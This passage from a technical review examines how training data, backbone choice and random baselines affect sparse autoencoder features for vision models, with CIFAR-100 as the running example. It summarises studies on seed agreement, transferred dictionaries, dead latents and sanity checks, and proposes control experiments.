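The training data can also affect how much two seeds agree. In *FaithfulSAE* (2025), Cho, Oh and colleagues suggest that SAEs become unstable when their training data is unlike the data the model learned from. They had language models generate text from only a start marker, trained TopK SAEs on this text, and compared them with SAEs trained on existing datasets. Most runs used about 100 million tokens.

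For Pythia-2.8B, two SAEs trained with different seeds shared 29% of their features when trained on text the model had generated. The overlap was 23% on text generated by the smaller Pythia-1.4B, 22% on each of two instruction datasets, and 13% on a third, FLAN. All the SAEs had the same settings, so the kind of text probably affected the overlap.

The results on web text fit this pattern less well. For each of five other models, SAEs trained on the Pile agreed more across seeds than SAEs trained on the model's own text, and SAEs trained on FineWeb, another web collection, did so for four of the five. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what the models represent. If so, variety may matter more than similarity to the model's own output. Each comparison used only two seeds, so gaps of a percentage point or two may be due to chance.

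When the backbone is CLIP, I expect sparse autoencoder features trained on CIFAR-100 to vary more between seeds than those trained on an equal number of ordinary web images, because CIFAR-100 covers few subjects and its enlarged 32-pixel photographs are unlike most of the web images CLIP learned from. Nobody seems to have measured this.

### Comparing CIFAR-100 with ImageNet against seed variation

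The CLIP experiment proposed in the previous section included only one extra ImageNet SAE to measure seed variation. Three SAEs per collection would give three pairs within ImageNet, three within CIFAR-100 and nine across the two. All six SAEs should have the same dictionary size and L0. The percentages in this table are invented.

| Shared within ImageNet | Shared within CIFAR-100 | Shared across | What it would suggest |
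|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 43% | 42% | The training images make little difference |
| 45% | 43% | 15% | The training images change many features |
| 45% | 12% | 14% | The CIFAR-100 features are themselves unstable |

If two ImageNet SAEs also shared only 15%, a match rate of 15% across the two collections would be no evidence against CIFAR-100.

Comparing seeds doesn't reveal errors caused by the particular photographs in CIFAR-100, because every run trains on the same ones. In the earlier calculation, an atom learned from five photographs had a similarity of 0.75 to the true direction. A run with a second seed could learn the same flawed atom, and the two would agree perfectly. An ImageNet atom learned from 128 photographs would have a similarity of about 0.73 to either of them, if the unrelated content in the two collections is independent. Training on different random halves of CIFAR-100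 would expose this error, though each half has only 25,000 images.

A feature's absence from CIFAR-100 runs is the safest evidence of an effect of the training images when the feature appears in nearly every ImageNet run. If a feature has a 95% chance of appearing in any ImageNet run, its absence from three CIFAR-100 runs is strong evidence that the training images are responsible. If the chance is only 50%, the same absence is weaker evidence, because the feature would also be missing from three further ImageNet runs one time in eight. Three ImageNet runs are too few to distinguish these two kinds of feature, since a feature with a 50% chance appears in all three one time in eight.

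## Large-corpus dictionaries applied to CIFAR-100

To describe CIFAR-100 images, researchers can train the SAE on millions of other images and use CIFAR-100 only to see which latents become active. This requires far fewer CIFAR-100 images than learning the dictionary from them. Five photographs of a rare object are too few to learn a clean latent, but they can show whether an existing latent responds to that object.

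### Discover-then-Name

Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, built image classifiers this way. They first trained L1 SAEs on CLIP's output vectors for CC3M, with one vector per image and 200 passes over the data. The SAE for the ResNet-50 version of CLIP has 8,192 latents, so CC3M has about 400 distinct images per latent, compared with the six that CIFAR-100 would provide.

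They then named the latents without looking at any images. CLIP's text encoder maps words into the same space as images, so an atom can be compared directly with a word. From the 20,000 most common English words, each latent gets the one whose vector $t(w)$ is closest to its atom:

$$\text{name}(i) = \arg\max_{w}\; \cos\big(d_i,\, t(w)\big).$$

Finally, they froze the SAE and trained a linear classifier on its latents for each of four labelled datasets. The result is called a concept bottleneck model because the classifier's only input is the image's concepts. In one example, the latents "colorful", "spheres" and "fence" lead to the prediction "ball pit".

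The table gives test accuracy in percent. The first four columns are for ResNet-50. The linear probe is a classifier trained on CLIP's own vectors, and zero-shot CLIP uses only the class names. LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM are earlier bottleneck models with concept lists made for each dataset.

| Classifier | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, ViT-B/16 | CIFAR-100, ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
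| Linear probe | 73.3 | 53.4 | 88.7 | 70.3 | 83.1 | 87.5 |
| Zero-shot CLIP | 59.6 | 38.7 | 75.6 | 41.6 | 68.7 | 77.9 |
| LF-CBM | 67.5 | 49.0 | 86.4 | 65.1 | 77.4 | – |
| LaBo | 68.9 | – | 87.9 | 69.1 | 81.2 | 86.0 |
| CDM | 72.2 | 52.7 | 86.5 | 67.6 | 80.5 | 86.4 |
| Discover-then-Name | 72.9 | 53.5 | 87.6 | 67.5 | 82.1 | 86.0 |
| The same, SAE chosen per dataset | 73.2 | 53.9 | 88.6 | 69.2 | 82.1 | 87.4 |

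The fair comparison for the SAE-based classifier is with the linear probe, since both learn from the labels. On Places365, a collection of scenes, using the SAE does not reduce accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the SAE-based classifier trails the probe by 2.8 points for ResNet-50, 1.0 for ViT-B/16 and 1.5 for ViT-L/14, the largest gap of the four datasets for each CLIP model. Rao and colleagues took the CIFAR-100 probe results from the original CLIP paper, so part of the gap may come from differences in training.

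They trained all their SAEs on CC3M, so they didn't test the effect of changing the training images. The closest comparison is the last row, where they chose the best SAE for each dataset from several with different dictionary sizes, sparsity penalties and learning rates. This cut the CIFAR-100 gap to 1.1 points for ResNet-50 and 0.1 for ViT-L/14. For those two models, most of the lost accuracy therefore seems to come from the SAE's settings rather than from anything missing in CC3M.

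### What classification accuracy shows

An accuracy close to the linear probe's shows that the code retains the information that separates the classes. It doesn't show that any single latent stands for a concept. Suppose a linear classifier on CLIP's vectors gives class $c$ the score $v_c \cdot x$. Applied to the SAE's reconstruction, it gives

$$v_c \cdot \hat{x} = v_c \cdot b_{\text{pre}} + \sum_i z_i\,(v_c \cdot d_i).$$

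This is also a linear classifier on the latents, with weight $v_c \cdot d_i$ on latent $i$. Any dictionary that reconstructs the class-relevant part of $x$ well can therefore support about the same accuracy as the original vectors, whether or not its atoms are meaningful.

The ruler patch from the first section had two exact codes, $(3, 4, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 5)$. A ruler classifier with $v = (0.6, 0.8, 0)$ puts weights of 0.6, 0.8, 0 and 1 on the four latents. The first code scores $3 \times 0.6 + 4 \times 0.8 = 5$, and the second scores $5 \times 1 = 5$. The classifier works equally well on both, although only the second code uses a latent for rulers.

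So accuracy belongs with reconstruction among the five tests. A low score would suggest that the SAE had discarded information needed to tell the classes apart, but a high score does not establish coherence or coverage.

Rao and colleagues also ran a user study in which 22 people judged 15 individual latents, each from 12 images, and found them more consistent than CLIP's neurons. But the latents whose atoms were furthest from any word did poorly, and the study used no CIFAR-100 images.

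Another experiment tested whether the names predict what a latent does. A classifier with five latents per class was trained on a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background. The waterbird latents were named "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". Keeping only the latents with bird names raised accuracy from 57.5% to 71.3% for waterbirds on land and from 71.3% to 86.6% for landbirds on water. Removing the bird latents instead reduced both to below 29%. This is better evidence of meaning than accuracy alone, because the names predicted the direction of the change, but it covers only ten latents.

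A name that fits web images may also fit poorly on a small dataset. CIFAR-10 has few images that match "tower", so the strongest images for that concept include an ostrich's head and an aeroplane seen from the front. Rao and colleagues regard these as reasonable approximations, since both look rather like towers. But some images must rank highest for any latent, even if none shows its concept. A description of CIFAR-100 should therefore also report how strongly the latent fires on CIFAR-100 images compared with its training images.

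### CIFAR-100 through a dictionary trained on text

An SAE trained only on text can support good classification accuracy on CIFAR-100. Chen, Gallifant and colleagues showed this in a LessWrong post that they call a work in progress. They used a version of LLaVA, which passes an image through a CLIP vision transformer, projects the patch vectors into the input space of a language model, and processes them like words. The language model was based on Gemma 2B, for which text-trained SAEs with 16,384 latents already existed.

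They applied these SAEs to the 576 patch tokens of each CIFAR-100 image, pooled the activations over the tokens and trained a linear classifier. They report an F1 score, averaged over the 100 classes, of 0.83, apparently for the best classifier on SAE latents, compared with 0.85 for LLaVA's vision transformer and 0.75 for a ResNet.

A linear classifier on LLaVA's own activations scored only 0.48, but it used just the token that marks the end of the image. The SAE classifier had access to all the patches, so its advantage may come from pooling. A fairer baseline would pool the original activations the same way.

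Among layers 6, 10 and 17, layer 10 consistently gave the best results. Layer 6 needed more latents to do moderately well. Layer 17 did worse, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its specialisation for the language model's own task.

Among the pooling methods, summing each latent's activations over the tokens or keeping the 50 strongest latents worked better than keeping 10 or fewer. This suggests that the class information is spread over many latents, although the strongest ones may also be latents that fire on almost any image. Recording only whether a latent was active worked better than using its strength, especially with just three or five latents. With this binary code, layers 6 and 10 performed reliably even with only a tenth of the training images.

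Chen and colleagues also looked up the existing text explanations of latents that fired often on each class, after removing latents with more than 1,000 occurrences. The table shows some examples.

| Class | Layer | Explanation of the latent | Images of the class, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | 0 | Cooking recipes and server deployment | 30 |
| Dolphin | 10 | Underwater animals and marine research | 88 |
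| Skyscraper | 10 | Character names and storytelling | 62 |
| Skyscraper | 12 | Buildings and structures | 87 |
| Cloud | 12 | Divine creation and celestial glory | 92 |
| Cloud | 12 | Cloud computing and infrastructure | 89 |

Some matches are striking for a dictionary trained without images, and they generally improve in deeper layers. But the counts measure only recall. If each occurrence is one image, the underwater latent could fire on 912 images of other classes and still pass the filter, for a precision of about 9%. The cloud computing latent may really respond to the word "cloud", which a text-based explanation could easily miss. This latent and the storytelling latent could still help the classifier.

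*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) includes the same LLaVA experiment and extends the approach to PaliGemma 2, another vision-language model, using Gemma Scope's text-trained SAEs. The results are promising for transfer between text and images, but they also show that an SAE's accuracy on CIFAR-100 is weak evidence of whether its training data was a good source of visual features.

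### New photographs, sketches and artworks

Discover-then-Name trains a new classifier for every dataset. Keeping both the SAE and the classifier fixed while changing the images is a harder test of transfer. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) tests SAEs and classifiers trained on ImageNet this way, using newly collected photographs (ImageNet-V2), pencil sketches, difficult natural photographs (ImageNet-A) and artistic renditions (ImageNet-R). The table gives accuracy in percent with and without the SAE.

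| Test images | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with SAE | CLIP | CLIP with SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation | 83.2 | 83.8 | 79.7 | 81.9 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 75.0 | 75.5 | 70.2 | 72.5 |
| Sketches | 62.2 | 63.4 | 53.5 | 53.8 |
| ImageNet-A | 58.2 | 61.8 | 42.1 | 39.6 |
| ImageNet-R | 75.2 | 66.3 | 57.5 | 55.8 |

Olson and colleagues report mixed evidence for their conclusion that SAE features improve generalisation to new kinds of images. Accuracy rose in five of the eight comparisons on shifted images, but the largest change was a fall of almost nine points for DINOv2 on artistic renditions. With a ResNet backbone, the SAE lowered accuracy on every test set. They also note that more extensive tuning might have raised the accuracy of the baseline classifiers, which don't use an SAE.

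An ImageNet dictionary may therefore lose information that matters for unfamiliar kinds of images, such as enlarged 32-pixel photographs. Retraining the classifier on the new images might recover part of the loss if the latents still carry the information.

Olson and colleagues also examined individual latents using WordNet, a hierarchy that groups ImageNet's classes. For each latent, they found the smallest WordNet group containing all the classes it fires on, then calculated the share of that group's classes it covers. A latent that fires on three of the four classes in a group scores 0.75. Across all 40 layers of DINOv2, 479 of 491,520 latents scored above 0.99, compared with 6 of 491,520 random vectors and none of the 61,440 neurons. Examples include latents for whales, warships and woodwind instruments.

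The SAE clearly beats chance, but only about one latent in a thousand passes. The test is strict because a single stray class can sharply lower a score, and a good latent for "striped" would fail because stripes aren't a WordNet group. But it is lenient towards class detectors, since any latent that fires on just one class scores 1. The same measure would work well for CIFAR-100, whose classes form 20 groups of five. Flovik's latent for babies, boys and girls would score 0.6, because the "people" group also includes men and women.

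### One dictionary for many datasets

One direct way to test transferred features is to check whether a single latent can recognise a concept in a new dataset. In *ConceptScope*, Choi and Lim (2025) trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on CLIP's activations for ImageNet and applied it unchanged to six other datasets. For each labelled attribute, they used that dataset's training images to choose the best latent and an activation threshold, then measured F1 on the test images.

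| Dataset | Attributes | F1 of the best latent | F1 from LLaVA-NeXT captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | Objects | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| DTD | Textures | 0.57 | 0.40 |
| Waterbirds | Backgrounds | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| CelebA | Facial attributes | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| RAF-DB | Emotions | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Stanford40 | Actions | 0.78 | 0.80 |

These scores are a better measure of whether latents are meaningful than the accuracy of a classifier that combines thousands of them. The average of 0.72 had a standard deviation of only 0.01 over four random seeds, so the best latents work about equally well even if the dictionaries differ in detail. The rows are harder to compare with each other because F1 depends on how common an attribute is. Always answering "yes" would score 0.25 for an attribute present in one image in seven, but only 0.02 for an attribute present in one in a hundred.

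Choi and Lim's main aim was to describe datasets. They separate the concepts needed to recognise a class from those that accompany it by masking image regions and checking how CLIP's match between the image and the class name changes. An accompanying concept counts as a bias if it is unusually strong in that class. In ImageNet, for example, they found that about 75% of leatherback turtles are pictured on beaches and 15% underwater.

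This approach could help check a dictionary trained on CIFAR-100. For example, a larger dictionary with separate latents for camels and sand could be used to measure how often the two occur together in CIFAR-100, and so how likely a merged feature is. Choi and Lim didn't analyse CIFAR-100, but they mention that SpLiCE, which uses a predefined list of concepts instead of an SAE, has been used to compare the dataset's "man" and "woman" classes.

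None of these studies measures what share of a large dictionary is active on a small dataset. Choi and Lim kept only 3,103 of their 32,768 latents (9.5%), but the ones they discarded were too weak or too common on ImageNet itself. A count of active latents on CIFAR-100 would need to be compared with a count on 50,000 random images from the SAE's training collection, because many latents for rare concepts would stay inactive in any sample of that size.

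### Distinctions a general dictionary may miss

A dictionary that has to cover the whole web may have one latent for trees, while CIFAR-100 requires separate latents for maples, oaks and willows. Rao and colleagues didn't find highly fine-grained bird concepts, such as the body parts annotated in CUB, and they attribute this limit to the nature and size of CC3M. By contrast, the small CUB dictionaries of Klotz and colleagues had latents that responded to such attributes.

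The classification results on CUB are consistent with this. *Concepts from Representations* (Gong, Zhang and Dou, 2026) compares Discover-then-Name with a method that chooses its concepts for each task. This second method also starts from an SAE. A multimodal model then describes the images that activate each latent, and a language model scores the resulting concepts for the task. The method selects the concepts that best reconstruct CLIP's vectors for the training images. The table shows test accuracy in percent with CLIP's ResNet-50.

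| Classifier | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 88.8 | 70.1 | 72.1 |
| Discover-then-Name | 87.6 | 67.5 | 68.4 |
| Concepts chosen for the task | 88.6 | 70.0 | 72.0 |

The general dictionary falls furthest behind on CUB, where the classes differ in small details. Choosing concepts for the task almost closes the gap on all three datasets. But the two methods also differ in how they encode and classify an image, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. On CIFAR-100, choosing another SAE trained on CC3M recovered about two thirds of the gap between the two methods.

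The low scores for textures and emotions, the weakest categories in ConceptScope, are also ambiguous evidence. Choi and Lim attribute them to limits in what CLIP represents, but the SAE could equally have failed to give those concepts their own latents. A linear probe on the same activations would help to distinguish these explanations. If it recognised the textures much better than the best latent did, CLIP would have represented the information and the SAE would have failed to isolate it.

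For subjects far from ImageNet, such as medical images, Choi and Lim recommend training the SAE on the target domain, which is consistent with the advantage of the medical SAEs for language models. The case for doing this with CIFAR-100 is much weaker, because large collections also contain its everyday subjects, usually in more detail. CIFAR-100 is unusual in its low resolution, so a general dictionary may well have latents for blur that fire on nearly all of its images and don't help to tell them apart. One remedy would be to train the SAE on a large, varied collection shrunk to 32×32 pixels, which would match CIFAR-100's resolution without restricting the dictionary to its 50,000 photographs.

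## What the backbone and random baselines account for

A classifier on SAE latents can do well on CIFAR-100 mainly because the backbone already separates the classes. Similarly, latents may look coherent, or most of them may be dead, because of the backbone, the images or the test rather than what the SAE learned from its training set. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by changing the backbone while keeping the images fixed, and by replacing parts of the SAE or the backbone with random numbers.

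### Five backbones, one set of images

*ViSAEBench* (Gohil, Sheng and Feng) trained 60 SAEs on the activations of five vision transformers for the same ImageNet-1k images. The transformers were all the same size (ViT-B) but were pretrained in four different ways. The paper's seven metrics cover four aspects of interpretability and include a new measure of spatial coherence, meaning whether a latent's activations form a pattern across the image.

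The choice of backbone accounted for over 90% of the variation in three of the seven metrics and over 60% in five. Reconstruction error was the only metric on which the SAE's own settings had the largest effect.

These percentages don't show whether the backbone matters more than the training images, because the images never changed. Suppose two SAE settings score 0.80 and 0.82 on one backbone, and 0.40 and 0.42 on another. The backbone then accounts for 99.8% of the variance. If four more SAEs are trained on a poorer image set and each scores 0.30 less than its counterpart, the image set accounts for 36% of the variance and the backbone for 64%, although switching backbones still changes the score by 0.40.

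The Masked Autoencoder (MAE), which learns by filling in hidden patches of images, differed most clearly from the other backbones. At every setting, SAEs trained on MAE activations had no spatial structure beyond chance, while those for the other four backbones had a lot. *Sparse Groundings*, a separate benchmark of visual representations, also found that MAE was the exception among six encoders. On photographs with boxes drawn around objects, features from the object region beat the strongest control for the other five. Someone who had tried only MAE might have blamed the SAE's training images for its poor features.

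Gohil and colleagues also found that monosemanticity doesn't predict how well the latents support fine-grained classification. A latent can fire on very similar images and still not help distinguish two bird species. Across backbones, reconstruction error was also a poor predictor of how well reconstructions preserve downstream performance. We would therefore learn little about the effect of the training images by comparing a CIFAR-100 dictionary for ResNet-18 with an ImageNet dictionary for CLIP, whichever of these measures we used.

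### Dictionaries with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked how well an SAE scores if it can't learn properly. They trained three restricted versions on the same language-model activations as ordinary SAEs:

- The first has random atoms that never change. Only the encoder learns.
- The second also starts with random atoms, but each can move as long as its cosine similarity to its starting direction stays at 0.8 or more.
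- The third has random encoder rows that never change. It learns the atoms and the activation thresholds.

The table gives their results for BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160. The probing columns show how accurately one or five latents identify a known concept, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language Parisians speak.

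| SAE | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Random atoms | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Atoms near their random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Random encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, so current metrics can't show that features are meaningful. They reach this conclusion by comparing the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each metric. The SAE with random atoms comes close to the trained SAE on probing but is far behind on editing, while the reverse is true of the SAE with nearly fixed atoms. Across all their models and settings, the trained SAE was significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on explained variance, 21 of 30 on single-latent probing and 20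 of 30 on editing, with only three seeds each.

The second baseline is also less random than it seems. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction $w_0$ can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,w_0 + 0.6\,u,$$

where training can choose any direction $u$ at right angles to $w_0$. The atom can therefore reach a similarity of about 0.6 to almost any concept, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within 0.8 of one of the random atoms. That is correct, but partial alignment may be enough to score well. When they required a similarity of 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, probing fell to 0.637 and editing to 0.681.

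An edit that does nothing would score about 0.5 on the editing test, because the score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, even the fully trained SAEs score only 0.51 to 0.53. One baseline on Llama had an explained variance of zero and still scored 0.485. The small gaps between trained and random dictionaries in these two settings show that the test failed, and they aren't evidence that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones.

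In automated interpretability tests, fully trained latents scored 0.90 on average and latents with nearly fixed atoms scored 0.88, where guessing would give 0.5. Even with a random encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Training does not affect which directions these latents respond to, so any coherence must come from the activations themselves.

Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on artificial data with 3,200 known atoms, some much more common than others. All four SAE types explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9% of the atoms, nearly all among the most common. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. TopK did worse than L1 on Choi and colleagues' artificial data, so its advantage here may not carry over to other data.

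Their only vision experiment used CLIP ViT-B/32. They took the SAEs released with *Prisma* (2025) for layers 3, 5, 7 and 9, made copies with random weights, and compared the images that activate rarely used latents. Some trained latents at layers 3 and 9 looked clearer than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They reported no scores for this comparison.

The choice of trained SAEs may explain the weak contrast. Prisma's L1 SAEs for this model's patches have an L0 of 855 to 984 at those four layers, more than the 768 entries in each activation vector. If Korznikov and colleagues used these, the trained SAEs in their comparison were hardly sparse.

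There seems to be no published reply to their paper yet, but other work on the metrics affects its interpretation. The probing and editing tests come from Neuronpedia's *SAEBench* (2024), a suite of metrics for language-model SAEs. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* concluded that researchers should stop using two of the suite's other metrics, and that the rest are noisier and worse at telling SAEs apart than people had assumed. This noise could hide a real advantage of trained SAEs. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, by van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, found that most of the variation in automated interpretability scores comes from choices in the scoring pipeline, so a baseline is useful only if it is scored with the same pipeline as the SAE.

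### Coherent features from an untrained network

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the model underneath the SAE instead. They took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix. They then trained TopK SAEs on activations from the original and randomised models.

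The automated interpretability scores of the two versions overlapped for the largest Pythia model but differed more for small models. In a control, the researchers gave each word a new random vector every time it appeared, and scores fell to about chance. The test can therefore detect a lack of structure, but it doesn't show whether structure comes from the model's training or from the text.

In the trained models, however, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, while those in the randomised models still responded to only one or a few. Even an untrained network can produce a latent that fires only on the word "violin". Such a latent is easy to explain and can score as well as a latent for music in general.

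However, Neuronpedia found that SAEs on a trained Pythia-1B generally scored significantly higher than SAEs on a randomly initialised copy, though most of the metrics were designed for comparing SAEs on the same model. Heap and colleagues themselves cite a study of chess models in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* says other researchers consider Heap and colleagues' result valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline.

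One explanation that Heap and colleagues consider is that the input is already a sparse mixture, and a random network largely preserves it. The same could happen with images. Suppose the pixels $p$ of an image are a mixture of a blue pattern $q_1$ and a green pattern $q_2$, and an untrained backbone simply multiplies them by a random matrix $A$. Then

$$x = A(s_1q_1 + s_2q_2) = s_1(Aq_1) + s_2(Aq_2).$$

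The activations mix two directions, with the same coefficients as the pixels. An SAE can learn an atom along $Aq_1$, and the atom's top images in CIFAR-100 might be dolphins, sharks and whales in blue water. We would probably label the atom "sea animals", although the backbone has learned nothing about animals.

Real untrained networks aren't linear, but they still tend to produce similar activations for similar images, so images that look alike can activate the same latent whether or not the backbone has learned what they show. This risk is probably greater with CIFAR-100 than with larger photographs, because colour and layout make up more of the information left at 32 by 32 pixels. Coates and Ng's dictionaries of random CIFAR-10 patches were useful for a similar reason, because the structure was already in the images.

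If a coherent latent whose top images show sea animals also appears with an untrained backbone, those images are not evidence that CLIP has learned a concept of sea animals. The latent may still reflect something CLIP represents, since CLIP may well represent blue water too.

Nor can the images explain everything, since MAE's features differed so clearly from those of the other four backbones on the same photographs.

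### Why latents die

Dead latents can have causes other than too little training data. In *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, Simon, Adams and Zou (2026) link them to activation outliers. They trained TopK SAEs, each with 8,192 latents and $k=64$, on language, vision, protein and genome models. The share of dead latents ranged from under 5% to over 95%. Every language model had at least one run with no dead latents, but for many vision and protein models, most latents were dead even in the run with the fewest.

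Simon and colleagues could prevent most of these features from dying without adding any images to CIFAR-10, the source of all the vision activations. This suggests that the small images were not the main cause of the deaths.

They trace the deaths to activation outliers, entries of the activation vector that are large and nearly constant across all inputs. Suppose one entry is always about 1,000 while the others vary by about 1. Before training, a latent with a weight of 0.01 on that entry gets a constant boost of 10 and fires on everything. A latent with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. In general, if $\mu$ is the average activation and $w$ a latent's encoder row, its score at the start is

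$$w\cdot x = \underbrace{w\cdot\mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w\cdot(x-\mu)}_{\text{depends on the image}}.$$

The severity of the outliers is $\gamma = \lVert\mu\rVert/\lVert\sigma\rVert$, where $\sigma$ contains the standard deviation of each entry. If the varying part is roughly Gaussian, the share of latents whose score is negative on all $N$ activation vectors at the start is about

$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{C}{\gamma}\right), \qquad C = \Phi^{-1}\!\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right),$$

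where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. TopK makes matters worse, because a latent must also rank among the $k$ highest at least once. For $k=64$ and 8,192 latents, the dead share becomes about $\Phi(2.42 - C/\gamma)$. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, $\gamma$ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the share of latents that are never positive and 0.89 with the share that never reach the top $k$.

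The formula also implies that the number of images matters little when outliers are severe. With $\gamma = 10$ and one vector per image, it predicts that 34% of latents are never positive on 50,000 images, compared with 32% on ImageNet's 1.28 million. For TopK, the figures are 98% and 97%.

Training can revive some of these latents, but those with permanently negative scores stay dead until the bias $b_{\text{pre}}$ learns the average activation. On artificial data with $\gamma$ of 30 or more, 75 to 90% of latents were still dead after two million steps. Starting the bias at the centre of the activations solves this problem. For JumpReLU SAEs on DINOv2, it reduced dead latents after training from 62.8% to zero.

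The choice of centre matters because a few patches with very large activations can distort the mean. In one layer of a DINOv3 model, 57.6% of latents were dead at the start without centring, and 91.7% were dead when the activations were centred on the mean. None were dead with the geometric median, which is much less sensitive to extreme vectors.

Besides outliers, latents can die because nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, or because the learning rate or sparsity penalty is too high. In a centred SAE on the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5, no latents were dead at the start, but about 80% died with a strong L1 penalty. *Prisma* lists L1 SAEs for one CLIP model with 100% of latents alive at the first layer and 45% at the next. The penalties also differ between these SAEs, but the drop is another sign that dead latents depend on more than the images.

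A narrow dataset could still contribute by raising $\gamma$. If the images have more in common, the average makes up more of each activation and the variation around it makes up less. With $N = 100{,}000$, halving the variation would raise $\gamma$ from 2 to 4 and the predicted share of latents that are never positive from 2% to 14%. Simon and colleagues had no larger image collection for comparison, so we don't know whether CIFAR images have this effect. Measuring $\gamma$ for the same backbone on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet would show whether they do, without training any SAE.

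The 65% dead latents that Daujotas found on ImageNet may therefore have had little to do with the dataset. If a CIFAR-100 dictionary has a high share of dead latents, the centring, learning rate and sparsity penalty are worth checking before looking for more images.

### Controls for a small training set

An SAE trained on CIFAR-100 needs a random dictionary, an untrained backbone and images from outside CIFAR-100 for comparison.

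The random dictionary should include one version with fixed atoms and one with a fixed encoder, both trained on the same activations with the same L0, number of latents and starting bias. Korznikov and colleagues recommend using several seeds and reporting the gap on each metric separately instead of one overall verdict. A completely untrained SAE is also useful as a common zero point for comparing training sets. Suppose the best latents have an average F1 of 0.55 in an untrained SAE, 0.60 after training on CIFAR-100 and 0.70 after training on ImageNet, all on the same test images. The CIFAR-100 dictionary scores 86% as high as the ImageNet one, but training raised its F1 by only a third as much (0.05 compared with 0.15). The edited image pairs of Klotz and colleagues suit this comparison better than the monosemanticity score, which hardly separates trained SAEs from untrained ones.

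Agreement between seeds also needs a random baseline. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that in training with limited compute on stored activations, reconstruction can appear to have converged while the similarity between dictionaries is within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give. A quick CIFAR-100 run on stored CLIP vectors could easily have the same problem.

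One can make an untrained backbone by shuffling the entries within each of CLIP's weight matrices, which preserves their mean and variance as in Heap and colleagues' experiment, and then train a new SAE on its activations for the same CIFAR-100 images. Both SAEs should start from centred activations, because the two networks' activations may have very different outliers, which would give the SAEs different numbers of dead latents. Individual latents are worth comparing as well as averages. A latent for blue water will probably still appear after the shuffling. If a latent for babies, boys and girls like the one Flovik found also appears, it may be responding to skin colour and the position of a face rather than to a learned concept of children.

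A shark latent should be tested on images from outside the training set, both at full size and after they have been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged again. If it works only on the shrunken images, it depends on CIFAR-100's low resolution. If it fails on both, it probably depends on something else about the CIFAR-100 images, such as their backgrounds. The test set should include sharks out of the water and blue water without sharks. Preferably, the images should come from more than one source, because Olson and colleagues got opposite results on sketches and artworks with the same DINOv2 dictionary.
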